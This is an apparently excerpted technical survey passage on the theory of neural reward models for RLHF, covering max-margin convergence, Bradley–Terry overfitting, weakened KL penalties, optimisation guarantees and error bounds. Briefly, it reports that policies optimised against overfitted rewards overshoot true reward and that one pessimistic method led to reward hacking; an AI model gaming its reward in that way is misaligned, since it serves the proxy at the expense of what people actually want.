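The guarantee about the direction is weaker for deep networks than for linear models. Any direction that the parameters keep returning to satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. In a deep network, unlike a linear model, directions other than the best one can satisfy these conditions, so training may approach one whose margin is far from the largest. The direction also may not converge at all, and Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever.

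The length of the parameter vector grows like (log t)^(1/L), and the gaps scale with its L-th power, so the smallest gap again grows like log t, whatever the depth. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. When the learning rate was raised as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012, by which time the training loss was below 10^(−800).

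None of this covers a full language-model reward model, whose attention and normalisation layers are not homogeneous. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gets closer by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its starting parameters. Soudry and colleagues' theorem then applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, and the normalised change in the parameters tends to a maximum-margin direction. However, the approximation is accurate only near the starting parameters, while the theorem concerns parameters that move infinitely far from them.

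There is no finite best fit whenever the final layer is linear and the network can put every training pair in the right order. These assumptions are much weaker than the ones these theorems require.

### One unlucky comparison

Growing gaps between fitted rewards do limited harm while the ranking is right. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give a small example in which the ranking is also wrong. Three options, called "arms" as in bandit problems, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once. They choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so arm 1 wins each comparison with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

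The thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2 estimate the gap between them to within about 0.14 of its true value in most samples. With only one comparison between arms 1 and 3, the fitted score of arm 3 goes to minus infinity if arm 1 wins (probability 0.73) and to plus infinity if arm 3 wins (probability 0.27). In the second case, the reward model ranks arm 3 infinitely far above the best arm, even though the annotator's choice is consistent with the preference model. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then chooses arm 3 and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

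Gradient descent reaches this result slowly. Suppose arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of the 1,000 comparisons and loses to arm 3. Starting from equal scores, with steps of size 1 on the average loss, the gap between the scores of arms 1 and 2 settles near 1 within about ten steps. Arm 3 overtakes arm 1 only after about 600 steps and leads it by about 7 after a million. Early stopping exploits this delay, and so does Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose.

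Their theorem extends the example to every sample size n above 500. For each such n, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted rewards on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any constant. Each of the n comparisons is between arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n and between arms 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance of exactly one comparison between arms 1 and 3 is at least 0.36, and the chance that arm 3 wins it is at least 0.26, so both happen with probability above 0.09. With the same probability, the policy that picks the top-scoring arm loses one unit of true reward.

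The bound is conservative. For large n, arm 3 is compared at least once and wins every time in about 11% of datasets, and loses every time in about 40%. The expected loss is infinite in both cases because new comparisons would sometimes have the opposite result.

The standard result that maximum likelihood finds the true rewards as the data grow still holds when the probability of each comparison is fixed, because every arm then eventually takes part in many comparisons. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the rare pair gets rarer as n grows, so the expected number of comparisons for arm 3 stays at one. Language-model data are more like this construction, since a larger dataset mostly contains new answers rather than more comparisons of old ones. With twenty rarely compared arms instead of one, the chance that at least one ends up infinitely far above arm 1 rises to about 90%.

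The example leaves out shared parameters. Because a real reward model has them, an answer's score depends on comparisons involving similar answers as well as its own. Those other comparisons can offset an unrepresentative label, but only if the network does not fit that label anyway.

### Longer fitting weakens the KL penalty

In the formula for the ideal policy, the reward and the KL coefficient appear only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If developers fit the reward model for longer and the rewards grow, the KL penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward, even though β is fixed.

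In the ten-out-of-ten example, let the reference policy give A and B 50% each, and let β = 2. The ideal policy then gives A a probability of σ(Δ/2), which is 75% if fitting stops at t = 10, 91% at t = 100 and 99% at t = 10,000. The gap Δ doubles between t = 100 and t = 10,000, so β would have to double to 4 to keep A's probability at 91%. For a model with many pairs, longer fitting is exactly equivalent to lowering β only once the direction has settled, because before that it also changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

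A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran simulations with a gold reward model and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. If the result holds more generally, a policy trained on an inflated reward follows the same curve of true reward against distance but moves further along it, possibly past the peak.

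*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between them. The ideal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero however large β is, so the penalty no longer works. This can also happen when preferences are not unanimous, because a small sample can be unanimous by chance. When 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose y about half the time.

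The underlying problem is that the Bradley–Terry model measures how strongly people prefer an answer by how often they choose it. Everyone may prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, even though nobody thinks the difference is large. The fitted difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, which rises about as much between 99% and 99.6% as between 50% and 73%.

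Azar and colleagues direct the objection mainly at DPO. One of their experiments had three possible answers and one comparison per pair, with consistent labels. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the winning answer at every penalty strength they tried. They suggest that ordinary RLHF is less exposed because developers underfit or regularise the reward model, which keeps the reward gaps finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same point.

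Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise presents IPO as a response to overfitting in methods based on the Bradley–Terry model. When A always beats B and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the IPO policy chooses A with probability σ(1/(2β)). This probability is 62% at β = 1 and falls towards 50% as β grows.

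### Restoring a finite scale

One can also keep the Bradley–Terry loss and control the size of the reward. If both scores must lie between −1 and 1, the gap in the ten-out-of-ten example stops growing at 2, and the policy with β = 2 gives A a probability of 73% however long the fitting lasts. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)Δ² to the average loss stops the gap at 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and at 3.36 for λ = 0.01. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation before training the policy, as Christiano and colleagues did, cancels any common factor c. Each method gives β a stable meaning again, but the scale of the reward then depends at least partly on the bound, penalty or normalisation rather than on people's choices alone.

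Normalising the rewards across the arms keeps their scale finite but does not guarantee the right order. In the unlucky version of the three-armed example, the normalised scores approach −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 as the score of arm 3 grows. Arm 3 still ranks first, and the difference between arms 1 and 2, which a thousand comparisons had established, disappears. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the ideal policy for these scores chooses arm 3 about 81% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.10, compared with 0.33 for the reference policy.

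Zhu and colleagues found a related problem with a pessimistic method, which subtracts more from the scores of arms that people have compared less often. Its guarantee requires bounded rewards, but the rewards in their simulation were unbounded. The method overfitted and led to reward hacking, because no finite deduction can offset a score that grows without limit.

A penalty on the squared scores can restore the order if it is strong enough, because it shrinks a gap based on a single comparison far more than one based on a thousand. Adding (λ/2)(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²) to the total loss leaves arm 3 about 0.2 above arm 1 when λ = 1. At λ = 2, arm 1 again has the highest score, by about 0.1, and the gap between arms 1 and 2 has barely changed.

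## Does gradient descent find a good fit when the reward model is a neural network?

In practice, gradient descent usually reaches a low training loss, but the theoretical guarantees are either weak or assume conditions far from how developers train reward models. Stronger guarantees are difficult to prove because a network's rewards are not a linear function of its weights. Although the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the rewards, it can therefore have stationary points in the weights that are not best fits.

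### Convex in the rewards, not in the weights

Even a network with two weights can have a loss that is not convex in those weights. One example is a network fitted to the ten comparisons in which A beats B seven times, with input x equal to 1 for A and 0 for B. The first layer multiplies x by u and the second multiplies the result by v, so the reward gap is Δ = uv. The average loss as a function of Δ has a single minimum of 0.611 at Δ = 0.847, so every pair of weights on the curve uv = 0.847 reaches it. The points (0.92, 0.92) and (−0.92, −0.92) both lie on that curve, but the loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is 0.693, and a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

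The gradient with respect to (u, v) is (σ(uv) − 0.7)·(v, u), which is zero at the origin. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent starting from (0.01, 0.01) with steps of size 1 escapes slowly, and the gap is only 0.13 after 20 steps but reaches 0.77 after 30. Starting from (0.5, −0.5), it converges to the saddle point, although a little noise would push it away.

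With a ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, gradient descent can get permanently stuck. The score becomes v·max(0, ux). If u is negative, A scores 0 for any v, both derivatives are zero, and the loss stays at 0.693. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, note that typical deep feed-forward networks have suboptimal stationary points.

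Adding weights does not make the loss convex again. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) show in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that when a network has more weights than labels to fit, the best fits generally form a curved surface, and the loss is not convex even close to it. In the two-weight network, (1.30, 0.65) and (0.65, 1.30) both fit well, but their midpoint gives a gap of 0.95, which is too large. So any guarantee for large networks must rely on a property other than convexity.

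### Smoothness alone

The weakest useful assumption is that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most K times the distance the weights move. A gradient step of size 1/K then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2K). If the loss starts at most D above its lower limit, it can fall by at most D in total, so within about 2KD/ε² steps gradient descent reaches an approximate stationary point, where the gradient's length is at most ε.

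Real training estimates the gradient from a small batch of pairs. If the estimate is unbiased with variance at most V, and the noise is not small compared with ε, stochastic gradient descent needs a number of gradients of order

K·D·V/ε⁴.

Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many noisy gradients. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues, 2019) proves that no algorithm using only such gradients can improve on this 1/ε⁴ rate in the worst case. If the noise also changes smoothly with the weights, the best possible rate becomes 1/ε³. The proofs use artificial examples in which each noisy gradient has only a small probability of revealing the next useful coordinate. The lower bound therefore limits what one can prove from smoothness, and real reward models may well train faster.

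The bigger weakness is that an approximate stationary point can be either an untrained reward model or an overconfident one. At (0.01, 0.01), the two-weight network has a gradient of length 0.0028, so it meets a tolerance of ε = 0.003 before training has begun, even though it gives A about a 50% chance of winning. When A wins all ten comparisons and the reward gap is itself the parameter, the same tolerance is met from a gap of about 5.8 onwards, where the fit is excellent but the gap is still growing. As Arjevani and colleagues point out, finding even an approximate global minimum of a general non-convex function is intractable, so proving more requires stronger assumptions.

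Smoothness isn't guaranteed either. In the two-weight network, the second derivative with respect to u is v²/4 at u = 0, which grows without limit as v grows, so a single K exists only if the weights stay in a bounded region. ReLU networks also have kinks where the gradient jumps.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The PL condition rules out bad stationary points directly. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that

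‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*),

where L* is the lowest value of the loss. If the gradient is zero, the loss must then equal L*. The convergence proof takes one line. A step of size 1/K lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2K), which the condition makes at least (μ/K)(L − L*), so each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/K.

This argument doesn't require convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which is not convex but satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative never exceeds 8, so each step is guaranteed to multiply the excess loss by at most 1 − 1/256. With noisy gradients and a constant step size, the excess loss falls at a linear rate only until it reaches a floor proportional to the step size. If the step size shrinks suitably, the excess loss keeps falling, but at the slower rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

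The Bradley–Terry loss does not satisfy this condition everywhere. For a single pair with a large gap Δ, the loss is close to e^(−Δ) but the squared slope is close to e^(−2Δ), so the slope shrinks much too fast. The largest μ that works at a given gap is:

| Gap Δ | Loss | Largest μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000023 |

No positive μ works for every row if the table is extended. *On Generalization of Decentralized Learning with Separable Data* (2022) contains an inequality that extends this argument to whole datasets. For a linear model on separable data, the length of the gradient is at most R times the loss L, where R is the length of the longest feature vector. Combining this with the PL condition gives R²L² ≥ 2μL, so the condition can hold for a given μ only while L ≥ 2μ/R². Training on separable data eventually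 takes the loss below this level, however small μ is.

The condition also fails globally for contradictory labels. In the seven-out-of-ten example, the loss keeps growing at very large gaps while its slope levels off. This does no harm because gradient descent never reaches gaps that large. Karimi and colleagues observe that logistic regression satisfies the condition on any bounded region, and they conclude that the linear rate holds for practical purposes. But their theorem assumes that a minimum exists, which rules out separable data.

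For a network, the region where the condition holds depends on the weights as well as the gaps. By the chain rule, the gradient combines how the loss depends on each gap with how each gap depends on the weights. The tangent kernel describes the second part. It is a table with one row and one column per pair, whose entry for pairs i and j is the dot product ∇Δᵢ·∇Δⱼ. That number tells how far a small step on pair j moves the gap of pair i. Let κ be the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, let n be the number of pairs, and suppose that all gaps lie between −B and B. Then

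‖∇L‖² ≥ 2·(κμ_B/n)·L,

where μ_B is the value in the table above for a gap of B. The loss falls at a linear rate for as long as κ stays away from zero and no gap has passed B.

Either requirement can fail. In the two-weight network, κ is u² + v², which is zero only at the saddle. In a larger network, κ is zero if two rows of the kernel are identical, as they are when the same pair occurs twice, and close to zero if two pairs are nearly alike. It is also zero when there are more pairs than weights. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape of Shallow ReLU* (2020) proves that the PL condition fails for shallow ReLU networks with a slight surplus of neurons, even in small neighbourhoods of differentiable global minima.

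Liu, Zhu and Belkin suggest a weaker version of the condition that suits reward models better. It has to hold only while the loss is above some threshold and only along the path that training takes before it stops. They conjecture that many large systems satisfy this weaker version.

### Faster convergence of the loss, faster growth of the reward

Another way around the problem is to replace the PL condition with one that suits the logistic loss, requiring the gradient's norm to be at least a constant c times the loss L. *Fast Convergence in Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks with Separable Data* (2023) proves this condition for two-layer networks under some regularity conditions. Under gradient flow, the loss then falls at a rate of at least c²L², so L ≤ 1/(c²t) after time t. This is slower than a linear rate, but it matches how the loss behaves on separable data with a fixed step size.

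Longer steps can speed up convergence. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves exponential convergence with a special step-size scheme. For example, if we divide each step by the current loss for the pair that A always wins, the gap grows at a rate that approaches 1, so the loss falls roughly like e^(−t).

At t = 100 the gap is about 100, compared with 4.6 for fixed steps. The optimiser converges much faster as measured by the loss, but it does so because the reward diverges much faster. A fixed KL penalty then has almost no effect.

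### Very wide networks

A sufficiently wide network can keep κ away from zero, because it can fit the labels while hardly moving any of its weights. The two-weight network illustrates this. Under gradient flow, u² − v² stays constant. Training from (1, 0) ends at about (1.22, 0.70) and raises κ from 1 to 1.97. Training from (10, 0) ends at about (10.0004, 0.085) and raises κ only from 100 to 100.01. In the second case u barely changes, so Δ = uv is nearly linear in v and the problem is nearly convex.

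A wide network spreads the change that u and v make here across many weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin show that, in a ball around a random starting point, κ changes by at most O(1/√m), where m is the number of neurons per layer. If κ is positive at the start and the network is wide enough, κ stays positive throughout the ball. For the squared loss, gradient descent then converges at a linear rate to a global minimum inside the ball.

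That argument does not carry over directly to the Bradley–Terry loss, which may have no minimum, inside the ball or elsewhere. *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (2019) gives the same reason, that the parameters diverge, for abandoning the linear-rate proof under the logistic loss. It instead assumes that a linear model built from the network's gradients can separate the data, which is a weaker requirement than a positive κ.

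Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, prove a result specifically for preferences. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, sees which one a person prefers, and refits its reward model to all the comparisons so far. Their network minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ are the weights and θ₀ their starting values. The second term keeps the weights near the start and ensures that a minimum exists. The main assumptions are:

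- The true reward lies between −1 and 1.
- The tangent kernel of all the options has a smallest eigenvalue above a positive constant, so no two options look the same to the network.
- Every input has length 1 and consists of two identical halves. Together with a mirrored random initialisation, this makes the network give every option a score of zero at the start.
- The width exceeds a polynomial in the number of rounds, the depth and several other quantities.

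With high probability, the error in the fitted gap between any two options is then at most

ν·s(x, x′) + 2e.

The factor s(x, x′) is large if earlier comparisons carried little information about the difference between x and x′, and ν sets the width of the confidence interval. The term e is the error from treating the network as linear. After t comparisons, it is proportional to m^(−1/6)·t^(4/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the network's width. Ten times as many comparisons therefore require a network about 10⁸ times as wide to keep e constant. To make e as small as 1/T after T rounds, as the proof requires, m must grow like T¹⁴.

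*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) reduces the required width to T⁶ neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms, where T is the number of comparisons. Its algorithm measures uncertainty using only the gradients of the last layer. Comparable bandit results for numerical rewards need T³. The requirements differ because a least-squares estimate has an explicit formula, which makes its size easy to bound, whereas the Bradley–Terry estimate has none. For 1,000 comparisons, T⁶ is still 10¹⁸ neurons per layer.

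Verma and colleagues' theorem guarantees less about the quality of reward models in RLHF than they claim. Apart from the width condition, the proof sets the gradient of the regularised loss to exactly zero, so it assumes rather than shows that training reaches a stationary point. Their experiments do not test the theory either, because they use two hidden layers of 50 neurons, 50 gradient steps per refit and gradient features recomputed as the network changes, whereas the theory keeps those features at their starting values. On synthetic rewards such as 10(x·θ)², the networks clearly beat linear models, which suggests that the method works far outside the conditions of the proof. The assumptions have not loosened much since. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) still analyses the network through its tangent kernel and requires inputs with two identical halves.

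### Frozen features

Freezing every layer except the last removes the non-convexity. In the two-weight network, fixing u = 1 gives Δ = v. In a language model, freezing the earlier layers gives the linear reward model discussed earlier, whose convergence does not depend on assumptions about width or random initialisation.

The drawback is that the frozen features may not capture what people care about. Nika and colleagues bound how much true reward the final policy loses. If the best linear reward differs from the true reward by at most ε on every answer, the bound grows by 2ε, and more data does not reduce that term. For example, a reward model whose frozen features don't encode factual errors can reach the global minimum of its loss and still fail to detect them. The very wide networks have a similar limitation, because training barely changes their features from their random initial values.

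### A result in which the features are learned

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a network that has to find its features. The input x, which stands for a prompt and answer together, is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers. The true reward depends on it only through one hidden direction θ:

r*(x) = g(θ·x),

where g is a polynomial with an upper bound. The data are not comparisons. Each training example comes with a numerical score y, equal to the true reward plus bounded noise, and the network minimises a weighted squared error. The reward model has two layers and N neurons, each with its own direction w and its own coefficient in the final sum.

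In the first phase, stochastic gradient descent turns the neurons' directions to find θ, using a fresh example at each step, while the coefficients stay fixed at small random values. This is hard because a random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with θ, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. How strongly training pulls a neuron towards θ depends on the Hermite expansion of g, which writes g as a weighted sum of the polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. If the lowest-degree term present has degree k, the initial pull on a neuron is proportional to the (k − 1)th power of its overlap with θ.

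If g(z) = −(z⁴ − 6z² + 3), the negative of the fourth Hermite polynomial, then k = 4 and an overlap of 0.01 gives a pull proportional to one millionth. But the square of g contains a term of degree 2, whose pull is proportional to 0.01. If training could use y² as well as y, it would find the direction much sooner.

Exponential weighting makes this happen. Higuchi and colleagues multiply each example's squared error by e^(y/β₁), where β₁ is a temperature. The leading part of the gradient then contains

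y·e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

The higher powers of y bring in the lower-degree terms. Let p be the lowest degree that any transformation of the reward can produce, and I the smallest power of g that produces it. In the example both are 2. A constant fraction of the neurons reach a substantial overlap with θ after a number of steps of order

β₁^(2(I−1))·d^max(p−1, 1),

and an overlap of 1 − η after about β₁^(2(I−1))·d/η² more, ignoring logarithms. For the example, the first stage takes on the order of β₁²·d steps. Without the weighting, the exponent would come from k = 4 and the time would be of order d³. For d = 10,000, that is the difference between 10⁴ and 10¹² before constants. Each step uses a new example, so these figures also count scores collected.

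Raising β₁ makes the weights more even and weakens the y² term, so in the example doubling β₁ quadruples the time. If β₁ is too low, a few examples with very high scores dominate before the network has found the direction. The theorem therefore requires β₁ to exceed a threshold that does not depend on the dimension d. In an earlier analysis by Nishikawa and co-authors, the threshold grew with the logarithm of d, which would gradually cancel the benefit.

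In the second phase, the directions stay fixed and ridge regression fits only the coefficients, using T₂ new examples. This is the same convex problem as with frozen features, except that the features have been learned. Each example is weighted by e^(y/β₂), where β₂ is a second temperature and also the KL coefficient of the deployed policy. The ideal policy favours high rewards in the same exponential way, so the regression is most accurate on the kinds of answers the policy will produce.

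Higuchi and colleagues then bound the deployed policy's loss, meaning how much less true reward it earns than the ideal policy for the true reward at a target temperature β*. If the peak of g is an ordinary quadratic one, the bound is, up to constants,

|β* − β₂| + β₂ + M·C·[β₂^(−7/4)·(1/N + η) + β₂^(−11/8)·(T₂δ)^(−1/4)],

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The first term is the cost of deploying at the wrong temperature. The second comes from restricting the policy to a bounded region, which the proof needs because polynomials grow without limit. M is the largest size of the true reward in that region. C measures how well the weighted training data cover the answers of the target and learned policies. In the brackets, the first part is the error from having finitely many, imperfectly aligned neurons, and the second is the error from having finitely many examples.

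Halving β₂ multiplies those two parts by about 3.4 and 2.6. Offsetting the second increase takes 45 times as many examples, even if C stays the same. A policy that follows the reward more closely thus needs a much better reward model, and the best β₂ depends on the data available. The two temperatures need not be equal, because a high β₁ keeps feature learning stable, while a lower β₂ lets the policy exploit the learned features.

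Taking the weights from a preliminary reward model instead of the observed scores makes the bound much worse, though Higuchi and colleagues consider it closer to practice. The powers of β₂ then depend on the dimension of the space that θ and the neurons' directions span. If that space has ten dimensions, halving β₂ multiplies the two parts by up to 64 and 11. These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

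The first phase may not work with preferences. A comparison has only two possible results, so weighting examples by their label just gives wins one weight and losses another, and squaring the label adds no information. The sigmoid that turns reward gaps into win probabilities is non-linear and might serve the same purpose, but the theorem does not cover it. The squared loss also avoids the problem of separable data, because a numerical score gives the network's output a finite target.

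### What resembles fine-tuning a language model

A surplus of weights is the easiest of these assumptions to meet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that current reward models have between 350 million and 70 billion parameters, so even a model trained on a million preference pairs has far more weights than labels. This makes a positive κ possible but not necessarily large, and preference data with many near-duplicate answers would push κ towards zero.

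Language models are too narrow to meet the width conditions. Their layers are thousands of neurons wide, whereas T⁶ exceeds that once the number of comparisons, T, reaches about five. But these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a real reward model might still behave almost linearly during a short fine-tuning run. That depends on how much its tangent kernel changes between the first and last steps, which researchers can estimate on a sample of pairs.

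The starting point also differs, probably to the network's advantage. The wide-network proofs and Higuchi and colleagues start from random weights. Fine-tuning starts with a new final layer on top of features that pretraining has already made useful, which is more like starting the two-weight network at (1, 0) than next to its saddle. Pretraining may therefore have largely solved the problem of finding a relevant direction from an overlap of 1/√d, at least for qualities that are common in ordinary text.

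Pretrained features also allow a modest guarantee without extreme width. A developer can first train only the final layer, which is a convex problem, and then unfreeze the rest. If the loss is smooth along the path, full-batch gradient descent with small enough steps never raises it. The final training loss is then no higher than it was after training the final layer alone, even if the network never comes near a global minimum. Small batches and the Adam optimiser weaken this guarantee, since either can raise the loss on individual steps.

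## How close to the true reward does a well-fitted network come?

If the true reward depends smoothly on a few features, a well-fitted network can come close to it with a realistic number of comparisons. If it depends on a hundred, the known guarantees are almost useless. The guarantees also cover only the average error over the kinds of pairs that people compared, and they assume that the Bradley–Terry model is right. When that model is wrong, the fit still converges as data grows, but the reward it converges to may rank answers in an order that most people would reject.

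### A bound for neural reward models

Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for networks trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. Their network receives an embedding, a fixed list of d numbers between 0 and 1 that represents a prompt and an answer. They assume the true reward is an unknown function of the same numbers.

They measure error with a truncated KL risk. Suppose people prefer the first answer with probability p and the network predicts q. The KL divergence between the two is

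p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between people's choice probabilities and the network's is infinite if the network gives zero probability to a choice that people sometimes make. Fitting separable data pushes the network toward such zero probabilities. The truncated KL divergence takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of people's probability to the network's for each choice, replaces any value above a cap B with B, and then averages over pairs. If people choose one response in a pair with probability 0.8, the network gives that response probability 1, and B = 2, the truncated divergence for that pair is 0.22.

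Two constants describe the true reward. The smoothness β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives the reward has, and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The regularity α, between 0 and 1, limits how common lopsided comparisons are. The share of pairs in which one answer's chance of winning is below t must be at most of order t^α. A smooth reward on a bounded region is bounded, so α = 1 always works, but the constant multiplying t^α then grows like e^(2Q) if the rewards lie between −Q and Q.

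For n comparisons, n large enough, and a network with L layers, the risk is then at most of order

B·L·log²(n)·n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)).

The bound requires training to come close to the lowest training loss that any network in the allowed class could reach. Let Δₙ be the expected difference between the fitted network's training loss and that minimum. The theorem requires Δₙ to be at most a constant times the bound, so training can fall short of the minimum by only about as much as the statistical error. The theorem does not prove that any algorithm gets that close, and gradient descent has no such guarantee for realistic networks.

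The allowed class is also unusual in that no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value and only a limited number may be non-zero. The cap on absolute value ensures that a best fit exists even on separable data. The limit on non-zero weights is harder to satisfy because ordinary training does not enforce it.

### The cost of dimension

With β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent in the bound is 4/(4 + d). Ignoring the logarithms, this gives:

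| Dimension d | Exponent | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 20 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 100 | 0.038 | 2²⁶, or 67 million times |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | more than 10³⁰⁸ times |

The theorem requires at least on the order of log n layers, so the bound contains log³(n). For d = 100, this makes the bound rise with n until n reaches about 10³⁴.

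Errors in the reward gaps shrink more slowly still, because they scale with the square root of the risk. At d = 100, halving these errors takes 2⁵² times the data. The same error in the predicted probability also causes a larger error in the gap when one answer is strongly preferred. If the true probability is 0.50 and the network predicts 0.51, the gap is off by 0.04. If the true probability is 0.99 and the network predicts 0.98, the gap is off by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers whose rewards are fairly close.

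A better proof would not remove the dependence on dimension. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, study a more general model, in which each item has its own score in addition to a neural network's score for its features. With N comparisons, their error bound for the network part contains the term N^(−β/(2β+d)). This term matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound Stone proved in 1982 for any method of estimating smooth functions. For β = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is 1/52, the same as for Sun and colleagues' reward gaps.

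Yet developers get useful reward models from modest datasets. HH-RLHF, a public dataset, has about 160,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to Fang and colleagues. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a reward model trained on only the helpfulness labels agreed with 72.6% of held-out helpfulness labels. Embeddings have thousands of coordinates, so this result would be hard to explain if every coordinate mattered.

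The most likely explanation is low intrinsic dimension. The embeddings of real text may lie near a surface with few dimensions, or the reward may depend on only a few directions, as in Higuchi and colleagues' model, where it depends on one hidden direction. If four numbers determined the reward and the network could find them, the first row of the table would apply. Sun and colleagues' theorem does not establish this, because its d is the total number of coordinates in the embedding. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Reward Generalization in RLHF* that most classical generalisation bounds are too loose to be very informative for deep networks.

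### From errors in the reward to wrong choices

A reward model can be inaccurate and still give the best answer the highest score. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret, which is the true reward lost on average by choosing the answer with the highest fitted score. The paper assumes that every prompt has the same finite set of answers and that there is no KL penalty.

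The analysis first bounds the squared error of the fitted reward by balancing two sources of error. A larger network can approximate the true reward better, but it also fits more of the noise in the labels. The analysis enlarges the network by adding depth rather than width, because the number of parameters grows linearly with depth but quadratically with width. The width is fixed at 114(⌊β⌋ + 1)²·d^(⌊β⌋+1), where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. When d is much larger than β, the depth grows roughly in proportion to √N, apart from a logarithm, with a large constant of proportionality, 21(⌊β⌋ + 1)². The squared error shrinks like N^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithms, which is half the optimal exponent.

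For β = 2, d = 100 and 100,000 comparisons, the formulas give a network about 530,000 layers deep and about a billion neurons wide, so they are not a practical guide to choosing network size.

The second step uses a margin condition, which requires that the best answer seldom win by a narrow margin. The share of prompts on which it beats a given rival with a probability of at most 0.5 + t must be at most of order t^(γ/(1−γ)). Here γ (α in the paper) lies between 0 and 1, and a larger γ means people's preferences are clearer. Halving t halves this bound at γ = 0.5 and divides it by 16 at γ = 0.8.

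The theorem bounds the regret by a constant times E^(1/(3−2γ)), where E is the mean squared error of the fitted reward. Clear preferences help because a small error can change which answer is chosen only where the best answer is barely ahead.

The effect is real, but the exponent can be improved. When the fitted reward picks a wrong answer, the true reward lost, G, is at most the sum of the errors on the two answers involved. The average loss is therefore at most of order E^(1/2), with no margin condition at all. That already beats the theorem for every γ below 0.5. To use the margin condition as well, split the prompts at a threshold t. Those with G ≤ t are rare and cost at most about t·t^(γ/(1−γ)) in total. For the rest, G is less than G²/t, so they cost at most about E/t. The best choice of t gives E^(1/(2−γ)):

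| Clarity γ | Exponent of E in the theorem | Exponent from the argument above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 1 |

Clear preferences also have a drawback, because lopsided votes make it easy to tell which answer is better but hard to tell by how much. The bound on E, like Nika and colleagues' bound, contains the inverse of the loss's curvature at the largest reward gap, so it grows quickly with that gap. The same difficulty led Sun and colleagues to recommend close comparisons.

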